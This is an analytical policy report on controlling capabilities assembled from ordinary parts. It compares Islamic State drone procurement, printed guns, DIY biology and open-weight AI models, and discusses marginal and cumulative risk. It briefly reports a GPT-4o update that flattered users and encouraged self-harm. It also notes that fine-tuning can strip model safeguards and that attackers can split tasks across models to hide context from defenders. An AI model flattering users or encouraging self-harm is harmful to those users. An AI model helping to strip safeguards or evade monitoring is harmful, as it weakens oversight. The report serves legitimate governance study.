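# Controlling capabilities assembled from freely available components and open AI models

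## What it means to assemble a capability from uncontrolled parts

People can assemble some dangerous capabilities largely from parts that anyone may buy. In 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State fitted hobbyist camera drones with cheap add-ons and used them to drop small munitions in Iraq and Syria. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces one of the group's drones, which was bought from an Indian website in August 2016, activated that November, apparently in the United Kingdom, and found soon afterwards in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar.

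As far as the record goes, the sellers did nothing illegal. Rassler examined the orders that one of the group's buying networks placed with North American firms and concluded that they "appear to have been legal", although the buyer used false names. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) describes two more drones that investigators traced to a Middle Eastern company. The company sold for cash and kept no customer records, and the investigators found no evidence that it was complicit. None of the goods these sellers supplied were weapons at the time of sale. It is therefore hard to identify a point at which the law could have stopped the weapon, and a ban on every part would mostly affect farmers, surveyors and film crews. AI models that anyone can download raise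 the same difficulty, and the fact that nobody has to ship anything adds to it.

### Components, chokepoints and substitutes

A component is an item, file, service, skill or AI model that has many purposes and that somebody uses as one part of something larger. An assembled capability is something a person can do only by combining several components. The Islamic State drone is a slightly imperfect example, because the group could never lawfully hold the munitions. It had acquired explosives and weapons factories by capturing cities and military sites. The common pattern is probably a combination of mostly ordinary parts with one or two that the law already restricts and that most would-be attackers find hard to get.

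A chokepoint is a step, supplier, person or place that most routes to a capability pass through, so that control there affects the whole. Substitution means replacing a controlled component with another that does the same job. Substitution can weaken a chokepoint, as two accounts that the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research collected from governments show. A European civil aviation authority had its staff build a large drone from parts bought from open online sources. They judged the electric engine to be the most important part to control, since the alternatives take much more money and skill, but said that electric engines are found in almost any product. A government with long experience of drone attacks described a recent one that used a wooden aircraft with a lawnmower engine.

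So a part can be indispensable to most builders and still be a poor chokepoint. Control works only if someone can monitor the ways people get the part, and if the substitutes are bad enough, or hard enough to use, that people who lose access to it give up or slow down. The aviation authority's test is evidence about what a newcomer would do, while the lawnmower engine shows what a committed group did under pressure. A rule that fails to stop such a group may still stop a newcomer.

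An assembled capability differs from a dual-use item, which is one thing with both a civilian and a military use. Export officials screen dual-use items by checking whether the specification, the buyer and the stated purpose fit together. In May 2021 Philippine officials held back 117 boxes of servomotors (motors that move parts to exact positions) because the model exceeded what the declared civilian purpose required. A hobby drone shipped to a hobbyist's address shows no such mismatch. The same object can be both a dual-use item on an export list and a component in somebody's workshop, but a rule written for dual-use items often misses its use as a component.

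Stolen and smuggled weapons pose a different problem, because the law already bars the holder from having them and a lock, a guard or a border has failed. When the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research asked governments how armed groups obtain drones or try to, 14 of the 21 that answered reported commercial purchase and 5 reported theft or loss from lawful owners. Eleven reported cross-border trafficking, so evidently many groups use both purchase and trafficking. The sample is small and the governments chose whether to answer, but it suggests that preventing theft would not affect most of the supply.

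### What it means to publish a model's weights

The AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The trained weights are saved as files, and a copy of those files works exactly as well as the original.

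The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through an app or by sending requests from their own software. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, although many people call the models "open source". An outsider can use and change such a model but not rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for control because they contain the result of the expensive training.

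Anyone with suitable hardware can run the downloaded model privately. A firm can keep sensitive records on its own premises, and it gets a tool that no supplier can alter or discontinue. But the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, moderate its use or withdraw access. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes this as a loss of both control and visibility.

Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. People do this to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, are separate from the model, and whoever runs it can leave them off. Most users have no reason to remove safeguards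 and many lack the skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a capable team can remove them once and publish the altered version for everyone else.

Users can also combine the model with search engines, databases, programs that act on its output and other models, which makes it a component in the full sense. A developer may remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences, but a user can still supply the missing information through a tool, and the model can work with it. The largest models, however, take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so for those models Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

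Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own service, the company could fix the problem by going back to the earlier version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to have more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies they already had.

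Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can take a model's files down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy that someone has kept or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Licence terms help less, and Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence forbade it. Release is therefore "irreversible" in that the developer cannot recall the model, but this does not establish how many people will go to the trouble of finding a withdrawn one.

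Thieves could also put a closed model's weights into circulation, though no confirmed theft was publicly known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The obvious remedy would be better security, as with stolen weapons. Security doesn't address open weights, because someone with the right to publish them did so.

### Four places to apply a rule

Lawmakers and companies can try to interrupt the path from components to harm at four points: the release of a component, access to it, a chokepoint elsewhere on the path, and the finished capability or its use.

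A rule on release governs whether a component becomes available at all, and in what form. An AI model can be released in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company did this with its model GLM-5.3: vetted security partners tested it first, then a wider group got access through a service, and the company released the weights only after the safety evaluations. Control over release is strong while it lasts because it covers every later user, good or bad, but other developers may publish similar models. Open models trailed closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on the hacking tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so one company's restraint may delay access by only months if its rivals publish. The essay *Responsibility follows control* accepts that irreversibility is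 the strongest argument for blocking a release, but argues that blocking should still require extraordinary evidence because rules on products and their use are usually enough.

Access rules determine who can get an available component, and on what terms. Ten of the 21 governments in the UN drone survey said they require retailers to record sales by serial number. The developer of a closed model can do much more, including checking customers' identities, watching for abuse and closing accounts. It gives up nearly all of these controls at once if it publishes the weights. As Tse and colleagues note, a single release reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers and well-funded teams together, with no way to admit some and refuse others. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post, points out that people use "access control" to mean several different things, including limits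 on a running service, limits on who may sell it and limits on publishing weights. Of these three, only the limits on publishing weights concern a step that can't be reversed.

A government can leave the worrying component alone and control a chokepoint elsewhere in the chain, something the component has to be combined with. Someone who wants to turn biological knowledge into an organism may need made-to-order DNA, and the companies that produce it can screen orders and customers. That check works whether the customer consulted an open model, a closed one or a textbook. For the models themselves, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes using hosting sites and the big cloud companies, which rent out the computers on which many people run models. American law can reach those firms even after the weights are public. The commentary acknowledges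 that this leaves out facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction. Substitution creates the same gap in any such control, which works only as long as the other routes are worse.

The last point of control is the finished capability or its use. States can ban arming drones, keep drones away from airports, shoot them down and prosecute whoever sent them. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever software the offender used. The main advantage of these rules is that they barely affect lawful users, and regulators don't have to decide which component matters most. But the rules take effect late, and prosecution after the fact, though tolerable for a small harm, is a poor response to an epidemic.

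Losing control at one point makes control at the others more important. Tse and colleagues argue that once a model's weights are public, the work of control has to shift to training, before the model exists, and to hosting platforms and the rest of society.

### Drones, printed guns and home biology as comparisons

Open-weight models are recent, so the record of what controls on them achieve is shorter than for three older technologies. Investigators have recovered armed groups' drones and traced the parts back to shops. American legislatures and courts have dealt for years with digital gun designs for 3D printers, under a law that treats one part, the frame or receiver, as the firearm itself. In DIY biology, amateurs and community laboratories work outside universities and companies, using open knowledge and cheap equipment. The worst case there is very grave, and suppliers have experience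 screening orders. None of the three closely matches AI, and they differ from it and from one another on five features.

| Feature | Drones | Printed guns | DIY biology | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | The price of another drone | Almost nothing for the file; material and work for each gun | Almost nothing for written methods; supplies and skill for each experiment | Almost nothing for the weights; computing power for each use |
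| Ease of substitution | High for most parts | High; owners can make even the regulated part at home | Lower for particular genetic material, higher for equipment | High where rival models are as good; low for a model ahead of the rest |
| Visibility of use | Fair: people see it fly, and wreckage may carry a serial number | Low until someone finds or fires the gun | Low in the laboratory, but orders leave records | Very low on private hardware |
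| Severity of the worst harm | Usually local | Comparable to other guns | An epidemic | That of whatever capability the model helps to complete |
| Value of lawful use | High: mapping, farming, disaster relief | Narrower: hobby making and self-defence, with factory-made guns as an alternative | High: teaching, research | Very high and spread across the economy |

Whether a late control is useful depends on how hard the controlled item is to copy. Seizing the thousandth drone still keeps one drone from its buyer, but deleting the thousandth copy of a model's weights changes almost nothing. The closest comparison is with design files for 3D-printed guns. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research expect the transfer of designs for printing abroad to be "difficult, if not impossible, to detect and prevent". Someone still has to print each gun, however, whereas a downloaded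 model needs only a computer, though the largest models need a very expensive one.

Visibility matters for learning about misuse as much as for policing it. People know where the Islamic State's drones came from only because the drones left wreckage. A model run in private leaves no comparable trace, so an absence of recorded misuse is weaker evidence of safety for models than for drones.

The drone record could lead people to underestimate how severe the harm can be. Rassler reports that military officials believed the group's drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people in all. A society can tolerate a control that occasionally fails at that scale, but it can't tolerate occasional failures to control a pathogen. Biology is the better guide to the worst cases that people fear from AI, and drones and guns are the better guide to the more ordinary ones.

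A mistaken rule does more harm when it restricts something with valuable lawful uses. A ban on printed guns burdens the people who make them, but many of them could buy a gun instead. Restrictions on model weights would fall on researchers, small firms and whole countries that cannot afford to train their own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

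## Theory: when control of one part limits the whole

Restricting a component burdens its lawful users, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the harm noticeably less likely. For assembled capabilities it often doesn't, and a simple model shows why. In this model, a capability is a list of steps. A person must complete all of them, but each can be completed in one or more ways.

Suppose a capability needs three parts, A, B and C. Three products can serve as A, one as B and two as C, so there are 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 ways to assemble the capability. If a government bans one of the products for A, four ways remain. If it bans two of the products for A and one for C, it has banned half of all the products, but one way remains. If it bans only the product for B, no way remains. In this model, a control works only if it covers every alternative for at least one required part.

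That rule is a bit too strict, because alternatives differ in quality. If the best version of A works 90 per cent of the time and the next best 85 per cent, banning the best one hardly matters. If the best version of B works 50 per cent of the time and its only substitute 5 per cent, a ban cuts the chance of success tenfold but not to zero. Applying the rule also requires a complete list of alternatives, which nobody has. An official listing the alternatives for drones, for example, might well have left out the lawnmower engine. Before-and-after studies of controls are needed to measure how far people actually switch.

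### A worked example

Suppose a capability requires two steps, one of knowledge and one of physical work. With invented numbers, an attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting the knowledge right and a 0.05 chance of managing the physical work. If the two steps are independent, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. An AI model that raises the chance of success at the knowledge step to 0.8, but doesn't help with the physical work, raises the overall probability to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

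| Situation | Knowledge step | Physical step | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Model helps with knowledge | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Knowledge becomes certain | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model helps, control halves the physical step | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Model helps with both steps | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The model makes success four times as likely, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.04. Further help with knowledge cannot raise it above 0.05, because someone who knows everything still fails at the physical work nineteen times in twenty. A control that halves the chance of completing the physical work lowers the overall probability to 0.02, which is still double the starting point. To undo the model's effect completely, the control would have to cut that chance to a quarter of its old value.

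Halving the knowledge step would have had the same effect, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to prefer physical controls. They are preferable in practice because knowledge usually has more substitutes, and nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded.

These figures are also chances per attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10 per cent to about 34 per cent. If more people try because of the model, that chance rises further, and the ceiling of 0.05 does not prevent this.

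*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the same order to put real numbers on such scenarios. It first estimates each probability for a world without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. Its scenarios have more than two steps, and one cybersecurity reviewer had to estimate twelve probabilities.

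### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.05 assumes that people who have the knowledge are no better or worse than others at the physical work. That is often false, because skills cluster in people. In a group of 100 people, 20 might have the knowledge and 5 might be able to do the physical work. If all 5 are among the 20, then 5 people can already do both, and a model that teaches the knowledge to 60 more people adds nobody. If none of the 5 is among the 20, nobody can do both today, and the model may add all 5. The averages are the same in both cases, so the model's effect depends on whether it reaches people who already have the other skills and lack only this one.

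Independence also fails when one tool helps with several steps. If the model also doubles the chance of success at the physical step, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds rises to 0.08, eight times the original figure, and the old ceiling no longer applies. The effect is larger in longer chains. Five steps at 0.5 each give an overall chance of about 0.03. Making one of them certain raises that to 0.06, but raising all five to 0.7 brings it to 0.17. Modest help with every step can therefore add more risk than complete help with one, which is a reason to worry about general-purpose tools in particular. Experiments on combined models are needed to find out whether current models give this kind of help.

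### Judging a release by what it adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure for assessing open-weight models, based on the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
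2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm there would be without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the first three steps.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the worked example, the second and third steps produce the 0.01, the fourth raises it to 0.04, and in the fifth an assessor would notice that someone could halve the physical step.

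Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two harms. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security holes, because attackers already had free tools, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people who have not consented. People had faked such images with photo editors for years, but open models let people with no editing skill make them. There were already documented victims, and the models could run on a phone.

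The first of these verdicts, from February 2024, rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had. Open models are now only months behind closed ones at hacking, so that assumption needs checking again.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't establish that open models add to it. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only harms somebody has already thought of.

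### When small additions accumulate

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The 2026 edition also warned that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each looks acceptable.

In the worked example, suppose a regulator approves any release that adds less than 0.01 to the chance of a successful attempt. Six developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the chance of completing the knowledge step by 0.1. Each release adds only 0.005 to the chance of a successful attempt, so the regulator approves all six. By the end, the chance of completing the knowledge step is 0.8, and the chance that the whole attempt succeeds is 0.04, four times its starting value.

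The fault is in the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Had the regulator used the first kind, it would have stopped the second release. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed, and describes how the British nuclear industry avoids this with absolute limits. Under those limits, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, regardless of the risk at neighbouring plants.

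According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some AI companies' policies account for the moving baseline by allowing them to weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds such a provision in Google DeepMind's framework. The baseline can come down again if a company withdraws a closed model, but any increase from an open-weight model is permanent because people can keep copies of the weights.

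For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. "Exponentially" seems too strong for a harm with a difficult physical step, since the total in the example can't exceed 0.05 however many models are released. The warning fits better if each new model helps with more of the steps than the last.

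When several developers are dangerous at once, the risk added by each one can look small. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, to use the figures from a comment under the forum post *Marginal risk is BS*. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 99.2 per cent. If one developer stops, it is still 96 per cent. Each developer can truthfully report that it adds only about three percentage points, because the other two are so dangerous.

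Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably argue that refusing to publish a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already on thousands of hard drives, and that an assessment should take this into account. The method also doesn't require a moving baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones, and GovAI lists the state of the world at an earlier date as one option. An assessor can report one figure for what a release adds today and another for what all releases together have added since, say, 2023. Tse and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. However, they also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, so more capable models will qualify for lighter checks as that frontier advances.

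The reply is probably an adequate defense of the concept, but it doesn't settle who should act on the cumulative figure. No single developer caused it, and one that holds back alone may change very little. A government could act on it, or all the developers could under a binding agreement. For them, the right comparison is between a world with the whole class of models and a world without it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

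Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal-risk framework, make a broader claim in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. Their argument is mainly about misuse and has three premises.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from three premises that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. The first is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. A phishing email is an ordinary email about, for instance, an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to. The second is that the model has no access to this context, because the attacker can ask for the email and add the link later. A model could then prevent phishing only by refusing to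 write emails. The third is that refusals this broad would block far too much lawful use. For phishing, the defences outside the model are email scanners and lists of malicious sites.

They reason the same way about propaganda and biology. A propagandist could use a model that never states a falsehood to summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did. In biology, they say, the information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting the materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the agent. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

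A few kinds of output are harmful in themselves. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as an exception, along with copyrighted text memorised by a model. They originally also listed sexual images of non-consenting adults, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person has consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, because the loss to lawful users is tolerable.

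For these images, the first two premises hold but the third fails, so the argument depends heavily on how much lawful use a refusal would block, which varies from case to case. Refusing all emails would be absurd. Refusing a narrow set of specialist questions about dangerous pathogens looks much more like refusing nude images, even if most of the steps toward a weapon would remain open.

The second premise gets weaker as models do more of the work. A model that carries out a whole computer intrusion, from choosing the target to hiding the traces, has most of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor say testers should look out for this kind of automation to give defenders early warning. An attacker can still divide the job between several models so that none of them has the full context.

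Capability is much closer to being a property of the model than safety is. For instance, developers can filter training data without knowing who will use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, seems right to argue that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

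Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that open and closed release might not differ much in safety, but their own essay gives a reason to doubt this. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They point out that developers had published too little to show how well this works. Still, if safety depends on context, publishing the weights affects safety because it removes the part of the context in which someone could notice the misuse.

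### From large data centres to small open models

In AI development, the obvious required step to control is getting computing power. In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calls the assumptions behind this approach "Big Compute". Better models need more computing power, so the developers of the most dangerous ones are few, rich and easy to find. The size of a training run gives officials an early sign of what a model may be able to do, and both the EU's AI Act and the US executive order of 2023 used thresholds based on it. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and withhold. If these assumptions hold, developers have hardly any alternatives to a large data centre.

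Kembery argues that the alternatives are multiplying, and groups them under the acronym SHADOW:

- Small models, which are cheap enough for many more people to train and run.
- Hidden models, which regulators don't know about or can't reach.
- Augmented models, which users improve after release with better prompts or fine-tuning.
- Decentralised processes, which spread the computing over many scattered machines.
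- Open-weight models, which let a user skip the original training altogether.

In such a world, which Kembery calls "Proliferation", governments know less about who has which capabilities. They have to enforce rules against far more people in more countries, and they can't reverse a mistake. Older models remain a concern because someone may find a way to improve them years later.

The part about open weights has held up best. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on several tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the open ones. Kembery also thought it possible that an open model would soon take the overall lead, but that hasn't happened.

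The part about augmentation is also well supported, at least for safeguards. Fine-tuning removes them easily, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and a stripped copy grows with model size. Kembery describes an early case in which someone trained a model on racist hate speech and people downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before the host took it down.

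The evidence on small models is more mixed. Kembery cites one estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months, and another that the cost of matching a given model falls a thousandfold in five years. But the most capable open models still take a lot of hardware and expertise, so Kembery's account fits older capabilities better than current ones. It may fit current capabilities in a few years, when those models' weights will still be in circulation.

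Decentralised computing has the least evidence behind it. Kembery conceded in 2024 that it played no significant role, citing a marketplace that offered 85 high-end chips when a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. The lack of known cases of hidden models is not evidence that they are rare, because one would expect it even if they were common.

Computing power thus remains a plausible chokepoint for training the newest models and running the largest ones, but a poor one for models that are already public and cheap to run. As a rule of thumb for the remaining uncertainty, Kembery proposes going ahead quickly where an action is reversible and slowing down or pausing where it may do irreversible harm. Under this rule, a developer could be generous with access through a service and cautious about publishing weights. Deciding how cautious to be would require estimating how much each level of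 access helps malicious and well-meaning users, and Kembery expects even rough estimates to need considerable work.

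## Field investigations of armed groups' drones

Knowing which steps in building a capability have few alternatives requires knowing how people obtained the parts. Investigators have traced this in unusual detail for armed groups' drones. They found that many shipments of some goods passed through a few people and places, but they found no single part that would have made a good chokepoint.

### From the wreckage back to the shop

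Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) sets out the method behind much of this evidence. The London-based organisation sends investigators to war zones to examine captured weapons. They photograph each item, record where and when they saw it, and ask the troops who hold it how they got it. They look for serial numbers, which identify one object, and lot numbers, which identify a factory batch. They then ask the manufacturer who bought that object or batch, ask the buyer the same question, and continue until somebody can't or won't answer. They fill some of the gaps with customs papers, company registers and court files.

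Investigators often can't trace materials further because a seller kept poor records. At six Islamic State production sites in Iraq, they found more than a hundred drums of one industrial material, all carrying the same Istanbul distributor's label. The distributor had not recorded sales by lot before 2018, so it couldn't tell them who had bought those drums. It could only go through its customer list and point out an order that looked odd, which left investigators with a well-founded suspicion but no record of the sale.

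The sample is also opportunistic, because investigators see only what troops have captured and are willing to show them. They trace only a portion of it, usually the items that matter most to an inquiry. Conflict Armament Research analysed more than 40,000 items recovered from the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017, but it warns that its account of the group's buying is not necessarily representative. Branded goods with serial numbers are easier to trace than homemade ones, so the results probably overstate the share of parts that came from shops. However, police and journalists working separately came across some of the same people and places, which suggests that the investigators had found an important part of the network.

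Rassler added evidence that wreckage can't provide. Court records from an American terrorism case list what one of the group's buying networks ordered, from whom, and where the goods were to go. Documents that Iraqi forces captured in Mosul include a four-page form on which drone crews recorded their flights. The form's boxes for the type of mission included "bombing". Crews were filling in these forms in 2015, at least a year before the bombing campaign, so the group had evidently been planning the campaign for some time.

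Rassler combined court records with the serial numbers of recovered drones and counted purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The court records cover nine sellers in the United States and Canada. The serial numbers of nine drones led to seven other sellers, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. No company appears in both sources, but this is weak evidence that the group had many more undiscovered suppliers. The network in the court records was mostly buying items such as antennas and surveillance detectors, apparently for a project to defend the group against American drones. Shops that sell those items would not overlap much with shops that sell camera drones, however many suppliers the group had.

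Conflict Armament Research identified more than 50 companies in over 20 countries that had made or distributed goods the group used in improvised weapons of all kinds, including drones. Some of the goods had left the factory as little as six months before troops recovered them. The group was therefore buying steadily from outside, at least until 2016, and not just using what it had looted.

### The rise and fall of the Islamic State's drones

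The group first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one exploded as two Kurdish soldiers were examining it. According to Rassler, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month at the peak in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. In September 2017 there were seven reported sightings.

Many of the drones people see never drop anything, so comparing bombings with sightings may understate the fall. The counts are also rough, since Rassler's sources for the peak are two articles from February 2017 and the September figure comes from a newspaper report. Still, differences in counting are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

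Loss of territory is one obvious explanation. Rassler calls the group's control of cities and military sites a critical factor in its drone programme, and the group lost Mosul in July 2017. The end of the battle also left fewer targets within range of its pilots and fewer soldiers and reporters to notice a drone.

In the summer of 2017 American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who, according to officials, obtained, armed and distributed the drones. American officers believed the strikes had worked, at least in the short term. Troops also received equipment for disabling drones in flight, and the Pentagon started a $700 million programme to develop more.

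The case that arrests stopped the drones is weaker because the dates don't fit. In December 2015 an American-led air strike killed Siful Haque Sujan, who ran the front companies in the court records, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several people connected with them. The bombing campaign began ten months later. Spanish police say that Sujan's brother had meanwhile rebuilt the business in Spain under another name, with the same suppliers and customers. Police in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark made more arrests in late September 2017, after the drones had almost disappeared. The earlier arrests may have delayed the campaign or made it smaller, but they didn't prevent it.

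The effects of lost territory and of countermeasures are much harder to separate. Both happened in the same few months, and each made the other more effective, since a group that is losing a city finds it harder to replace a bombed workshop. A fair comparison would need an area where the group kept its territory but faced the same countermeasures, or lost territory without facing them, and Rassler had no such case. The age of recovered drones might also help. If the group could no longer get new drones, those that troops recovered late in 2017 should have been older stock, but nine traced drones are too few to show a trend.

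### Flight limits built into the drones

In 2017 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of hobby drones, changed its software to create no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria as a further countermeasure. That May it also announced that owners would have to log in and activate their drones. Otherwise, the drones would lose live video and could fly no more than 50 metres from the pilot and 30 metres above the ground.

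Unlike most controls, the no-fly zones applied to drones that had already been sold. However, they work only on the maker's own drones, and the Islamic State also built its own aircraft. Rassler quotes a technology journalist who expected that a skilled programmer could get around the zones and wondered whether they would also ground Iraqi forces' drones. Rassler does not measure the zones' effect. They appeared only months before the group's drones became rare, so they are another possible cause of the decline.

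In January 2025 DJI ended its mandatory no-fly zones in the United States. Its app now warns pilots near restricted airspace but leaves the decision to them, on the principle that the operator is responsible for the flight. A built-in limit lasts only as long as the manufacturer is willing to impose it, and developers of open-weight models have even less control over their product.

### A few traders near the border

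The list of 50 companies showed where the Islamic State's goods originated, but not how they reached its workshops. Conflict Armament Research spent 18 months investigating how they got there. It found that goods from unrelated industries and distant countries had passed through the same few people in southern Turkey, most of them in the border town of Akçakale and the nearby city of Şanlıurfa.

One family there ran a small mobile-phone business. In late 2014 or early 2015 it ordered six tonnes of the industrial material for about $18,000, the order that had looked odd to the distributor in Istanbul. The business's address also received drone parts and surveillance equipment from suppliers in Europe and North America. One of Sujan's British companies, which advertised till systems for restaurants, had bought them.

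A second family traded in fertiliser. Bank records indicate that one of its members and another man together paid nearly $200,000 for 78 tonnes of a food additive on behalf of two companies in Aleppo. Investigators later found sacks from these shipments in Islamic State weapons workshops. The family member denied any knowledge of the payments. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that either family knew it was helping the group.

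A document from the Islamic State's border office suggests why so many of the group's purchases passed through so few people. The office worked with established smugglers who paid local officials to let goods through the crossing. Whatever the group bought abroad, someone near the border had to receive it and arrange transport for the last few miles. In the required-steps model, the crossing was a step with few alternatives, even though each product had many sources.

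In April 2015, journalists photographed porters carrying fertiliser across the border at Akçakale, and the Turkish authorities then closed the gate to fertiliser. The border office complained that the closure had held up a 125-tonne shipment. But photographs from the same month show men collecting drums of chemicals from a river about four kilometres away, and a food additive later went through a different crossing 160 kilometres to the west.

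The finding also fits bulk goods and specialist parts much better than it fits the drones. Investigators traced seven quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones that the group used most, to independent distributors in five countries. One had been part of a consignment of 150 to a company in Dubai, which sold them one at a time over the counter. The company's supplier, a distributor in Singapore, said it had shipped about 100 a month there at the height of demand. Conflict Armament Research suggests that the group's buyers spread out their purchases because quadcopters were on sale everywhere and a bulk order would have required a large, traceable bank transfer.

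Arrests in 2015 give a rough indication of how important the traders were. In July of that year Turkish police detained the owner of the phone business and two of his brothers on terrorism charges. One brother told investigators that he was released after 17 months, having produced records that cleared him. Fifteen months after the arrests, the group's drones began to kill people. Losing one set of intermediaries didn't stop the programme, although it may have delayed it or deprived the group of particular goods. Conflict Armament Research is therefore right to say only that the authorities might have interrupted the flow of materials had they spotted these traders earlier.

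Controls on people can also target the wrong individuals. In November 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two men with the same names as two of the brothers. Conflict Armament Research concluded from census and company records that they were a cousin and an uncle who had nothing to do with the phone business.

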